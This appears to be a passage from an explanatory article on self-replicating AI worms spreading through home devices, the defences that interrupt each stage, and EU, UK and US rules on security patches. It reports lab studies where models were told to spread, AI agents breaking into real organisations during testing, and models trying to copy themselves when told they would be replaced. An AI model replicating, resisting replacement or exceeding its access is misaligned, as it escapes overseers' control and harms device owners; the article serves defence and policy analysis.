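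The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes another part of the argument, Zhou and Freeman's claim that such a worm would be hard to shut down because it has no central point. He told Scripps News that people can always turn computers off, and that AI companies talk of unstoppable AI to avoid responsibility for it. He is right about any single machine, but with two million boxes in two million homes, somebody has to find out which ones are infected and persuade their owners to unplug them. The difficulty of doing this doesn't settle whether the companies should pay for it.

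### Cases outside the laboratory

O'Reilly said in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had made a local model copy itself in this way outside a test. Scripps News reported in October that Anthropic had not yet seen a full rogue replicator. These statements are weaker evidence than a systematic search of infected devices would be, because an attacker who had managed it quietly would have no reason to announce it.

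Models have broken into real organisations, however. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three such incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. These break-ins are evidence that models can gain access to systems nobody built for an experiment, which is what the laboratory studies tested least. A break-in is only the second of the five stages. It becomes replication when a copy of the model starts on the victim's machine and attacks other machines.

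In all three replication studies, people also told the models to spread, so the studies did not test whether a model would do so on its own initiative. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although models in other experiments have tried to copy themselves when researchers set up particular conditions, such as telling a model that it would be replaced. For a household, the more likely danger is a person who releases such a worm on purpose, because the model would not need its own motive to spread.

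### Where ordinary protections interrupt the cycle

| Stage | Patching | Closed ports and strong passwords | Network separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a device | No effect | Hide the services that a worm looks for | Hides devices in other parts of the network |
| Gain access | Removes known flaws, but not bad passwords or settings | Remove the easiest ways in | Blocks attempts from other parts of the network |
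| Transfer files | No effect | Little effect, because an infected device can start the download itself | Blocks the transfer if the router also restricts outgoing connections |
| Start a model | No effect | No effect on the device itself | Can stop a small device from using a model elsewhere |
| Repeat | Leaves fewer targets | Leave fewer targets | Confines the worm to one part of the network |

A password on the debugging port would have stopped Anthropic's worm at the second stage, unless the model had found another way in. Setting a password is the easiest protection, and it also works against ordinary botnets.

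Patching helps less against an adaptive worm than it did against WannaCry. Suppose a device has three weaknesses, and the model has a 44% chance of exploiting each, which is the average per attempt in Guan and colleagues' runs. If the attempts are independent, the worm gets in with probability $1 - 0.56^3$, or 82%. Patching one weakness reduces this to 69% and patching two to 44%, so the owner has to patch all three to be safe from this worm.

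Delaying updates is also more dangerous. Guan and colleagues gave their agents public information about flaws disclosed after the model was trained, and 41 of 67 attempts on machines with those flaws succeeded. An attacker can therefore exploit a new flaw without waiting for a new model. But a worm that spends hours on each target leaves defenders more time to install a patch than one that spreads in minutes.

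Guan and colleagues describe their network as a worst case because it had no internal barriers. In a house where connected devices can contact only the home controller, an infected TV box would have trouble reaching the camera or the model server. This separation also helps after a clean-up, because without it one missed device could reinfect the others.

Internet providers might notice the transfer stage. Anthropic suggests they look for downloads of several gigabytes to streaming boxes, according to Scripps News. But a film can be just as large, so a provider would have to check where the data came from. Large uploads from a streaming box would be a better sign, although a worm wouldn't produce them if all its copies downloaded their weights from a public repository.

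The server that runs the owner's local model is probably the most useful machine in the house for such a worm. It already has the necessary memory, a working runtime, and often a graphics processor, so an attacker who controlled it could skip the hardest part of the fourth stage. A firewall that accepts requests to the server only from the home controller would block requests from an infected TV box.

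## Who must supply patches, and what happens when they stop

The most detailed rules on who must supply patches are in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, even indirectly. The UK has a narrower law, and the US has a voluntary label.

### What a manufacturer owes under EU law

The Act puts the duty on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under its own name, even free of charge. The manufacturer has to deal with security flaws in the whole product, including parts it bought from others, for a support period that it sets. Security updates for consumers must be free. Where automatic updates make sense, the manufacturer has to turn them on by default and let the owner turn them off. It should also ship security fixes separately from new features where it can, so that owners can get the fixes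 without the features.

The support period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time than that. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, presents five years as the general minimum. The period must also reflect how long people will probably keep the product, so a company that expects its ovens to last 12 years should support them for longer than five, though it may consider what its competitors offer and how long its suppliers support the main components. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

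Once an update is out, the manufacturer must also describe the flaw it fixes. The manufacturer can wait until users have had a chance to install the update, but it couldn't easily justify an unannounced fix like Ollama's for Bleeding Llama.

### Which products the dates leave out

The Act's two main dates still hold. NCSC Ireland's government page, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, updated on 11 September 2026, confirms that the duty to report exploited flaws began that day. The main duties, including security updates, begin on 11 December 2027. The guidance the Commission adopted in July 2026 didn't change any dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide.

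The Act's main duties do not apply to any individual unit that the manufacturer or importer first supplied to the EU market before 11 December 2027, even if a customer buys it later. Someone who buys an oven from old stock in early 2028 may therefore have no right to patches under the Act, even though buyers of newer units of the same model do.

An older product becomes subject to the full rules if someone substantially modifies it after that date. This could happen if a manufacturer used an update to add a language model to its old ovens, since new functions can increase the security risk. The rule is reasonable, but it gives the manufacturer a reason not to modify old ovens.

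### Reporting flaws that attackers use

When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has to:

1. send an early warning within 24 hours to the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency
2. send details of the flaw and any countermeasures within 72 hours
3. send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available
4. tell affected users, and explain what they can do to protect themselves if they need to act.

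Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the manufacturer's updates. A flaw that researchers find in good faith doesn't trigger the duty unless there is evidence of an attack, so Cyera's discovery of Bleeding Llama alone would not have triggered it.

These reporting duties also cover older products. The Act may therefore require a manufacturer to report that criminals are breaking into its 2025 ovens, but not to fix the ovens. Fines for breaking the main or reporting duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the article on fines applies only from December 2027, so it's unclear how authorities would punish a late report before then, unless national law gives them another way.

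### Smart-home assistants and open-source projects

The European Union classes general-purpose smart-home assistants as "important" products, along with smart locks, security cameras, browsers and operating systems. Manufacturers of these products face stricter checks before sale, but the classification doesn't lengthen the support period. Building an assistant into an oven doesn't by itself make the oven an important product.

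The manufacturer's duties apply to free and open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Signs of this include charging for the software and using it as a platform to sell other services. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit doesn't count.

The Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward has to maintain a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report exploited flaws. It doesn't have to provide five years of updates, and authorities can't fine it.

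Official sources are unclear about when stewards must start reporting, but December 2027 seems more likely than the manufacturers' September deadline. The article on stewards is not among the provisions that started early, and ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the platform as open to stewards "once applicable". However, ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes the stewards' duty alongside the September deadline, and NCSC Ireland writes that "all entities" must now report.

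### The UK law and the US label

In the UK, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations have applied to consumer connected devices since 29 April 2024. Each device must have a unique password or one the user chooses. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates.

The UK law doesn't say how long that period must be, so a manufacturer can publish a short one and still comply. Publishing the period helps buyers who compare dates, but not people who already own the device. Scripps News reports that Anthropic cites the password ban as an example of more secure defaults. However, the ban might not cover a debugging port with no password, which was the weakness in Anthropic's worm test.

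The US Cyber Trust Mark is a label for connected consumer products that meet security standards. The Federal Communications Commission approved the programme in March 2024, and the White House launched it in January 2025. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead it, withdrew that December, before any product had carried the label. Applying is voluntary, so the programme would not oblige any manufacturer to write patches even if the label were in use.

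### An oven, a runtime and a model in one household

Suppose a household in the EU buys a smart oven, installs a free runtime on a home server and downloads an open-weight model to control the oven. The table covers the case where all three were first supplied after 11 December 2027.

| Part | Who owes security updates under EU law | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Smart oven | The manufacturer | How much longer than five years the support period should be |
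| Free runtime | The supplier, if it supplies the runtime commercially; otherwise probably nobody | Whether the supplier makes money from it in a way that counts |
| Open-weight model | Probably nobody, if the owner downloads it separately | Whether weights are software at all |

The manufacturer of a connected oven has to protect it against unauthorised commands. It also has to secure its own cloud service if the oven needs that service for a function such as remote control. The manufacturer doesn't become responsible for a model that the owner connects to the oven.

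The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) gives downloadable programs, which include the runtime, as an example of a product. Ollama is free, but the company behind it also sells a cloud service, and a regulator could reasonably treat the two as one commercial activity. If so, Ollama would have to supply security updates even to people who have never paid it. A volunteer project that earns nothing from its runtime would not have to supply updates, although an organisation that supports it might count as a steward. The UK law covers devices and the software that comes with them, not separately downloaded programs, so it doesn't settle the matter for either.

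### Whether a weights file is software

The Act defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". On a literal reading, a file that contains only weights is data and not code, so it can't be a software product.

There are also arguments for counting model weights as code under the Cyber Resilience Act. Weights determine what a system does, much as code does, and a GGUF file usually contains a chat template, which is a script. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's guidance covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. A downloaded model is used in this way, though that doesn't make it code. The Act also mentions data poisoning as a risk that manufacturers of high-risk AI products should assess, so its drafters considered attacks on models, but only as part of a larger product. The January 2026 version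 of the Commission's FAQs has no question about AI models or weights.

Even if weights count as software, a developer owes updates only if it supplies the weights commercially. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid service might meet this condition. It might not qualify for the open-source software exemption, because that requires openly shared source code, and most open-weight releases leave out the training code and data. Nobody has settled what counts as a model's source code.

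The household probably downloaded a quantised copy. A person who substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's duties only if they supply the result commercially, so a volunteer who quantises models for fun has no such duties. A repository also doesn't become responsible just by hosting the file.

If the oven's manufacturer instead installs the same file at the factory, it has to deal with flaws in the oven as a whole, whatever the legal status of the weights. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that an attacker can exploit. If hidden text in a recipe could make the built-in model turn on the heat, that would seem to count as one, and the manufacturer would have to reduce the risk with new weights or stricter code. A household that assembles its own system has no company with this duty.

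### Devices that no longer get patches

A manufacturer that goes out of business has to warn its users if it can, but nobody else has to take over patching its products. The Act only encourages manufacturers to consider releasing their source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will continue the work. Manufacturers must keep updates available for at least ten years, or until support ends, whichever is later. This helps someone who resets an old device, but old updates don't fix flaws that attackers find later.

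Some devices can never be patched. Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. Many routers do receive updates, but his description fits the cheapest devices. He also said that buyers have no way of knowing which devices are safe. A published support date helps a little, because it shows that the manufacturer has promised to fix flaws.

Replacing an old device removes its flaws, but is expensive if the device is an oven that still works. Disconnecting the oven from the network costs nothing, and the owner can usually still use its front controls. A streaming box, however, is useless without a connection. An owner can also let an old device communicate only with the home controller, provided it doesn't need the manufacturer's cloud.

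Third-party firmware can keep a device in use after its manufacturer stops supporting it. For example, volunteers maintain OpenWrt for many routers and ESPHome for many small smart-home devices. But a device that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer will reject these alternatives. Releasing the source code wouldn't solve this unless the manufacturer also provided a way to install new versions. Untested firmware could also disable an oven's temperature limits, so for most owners it is better to disconnect the oven from the network.

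### What happened when a provider quarantined infected homes

Internet providers can act when owners don't know that a device is infected. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied this with a medium-sized provider and 220 of its customers, all of whom had devices infected with Mirai, malware that builds botnets from cameras, routers and similar devices. The study combined observations with a randomised trial. The provider quarantined some customers, restricting their connection and showing them a page about the infection and how to remove it. Others received only an email, and a control group received nothing.

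Within 14 days, 92% of the infections in quarantined homes were gone, compared with 74% where the provider sent no notification. Email alone had no observable effect. Most infections would therefore have disappeared anyway, but quarantine also removed about two-thirds of the ones that would have remained:

$$\frac{92 - 74}{100 - 74} \approx 69\%$$

The high rate without notification is probably partly because Mirai runs only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off and on removes it. In two other networks where nobody notified the customers, the rate was as low as 58%. Only 5% of customers had another infection in the five months after the first study. The researchers couldn't explain why this figure was so low, given that vulnerable devices in their laboratory were reinfected within minutes.

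The study covered one provider and one kind of malware, and its groups were small. A worm that saved a language model to a device's storage could survive a restart, so fewer infections might disappear on their own. The provider also has to detect an infection before it can quarantine the connection. Quarantine then restricts the whole household's connection because of one device, which could be serious for someone who works from home or depends on an internet phone line.

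### Whether support should last longer

The main argument for longer mandatory support is that people often keep devices for longer than manufacturers patch them. An oven that lasts 12 years but gets patches for five spends 58% of its life without them. The owner may have little reason to care, because a device in a botnet such as Kimwolf can work normally while criminals use it to attack other people. So buyers are unlikely to pay enough extra for long support, and manufacturers have little reason to offer it unless the law requires it.

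The cost of support is a reasonable objection, especially for small companies. If security work costs a manufacturer $C$ a year and it has sold $N$ devices, each extra year of support costs

$$\frac{C}{N}$$

per device. At an assumed €200,000 a year, five more years would cost €1 per device for a company that has sold a million, but €100 for one that has sold 10,000. A rule meant to improve security could therefore push small manufacturers out of the market. Old hardware may also be unable to run newer software, and a chip supplier may stop fixing a component that the manufacturer can't replace.

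The EU relaxes some rules for small companies. For example, authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, but small companies must still support their products for as long as larger ones do. Industry groups worried that the rules defined open-source software too narrowly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* reports that the Commission responded by clarifying that common ways of sharing code between projects can fall within the definition.

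There is a strong case for requiring manufacturers to support ovens, locks and other long-lived appliances for as long as they last, because manufacturers can include the cost in the price and they choose the components. It is much harder to justify requiring this of volunteers who publish a runtime or a quantised model, since they have no sales to pay for the work and can simply stop publishing. It makes more sense to put the duty on companies that build the volunteers' work into products they sell, as the Act does. Schneier wants AI companies to face liability too, like the makers of any other product. The EU has moved partly in this direction with a separate directive on defective products, under which manufacturers may have to pay for damage caused by missing security updates even if they weren't at fault.
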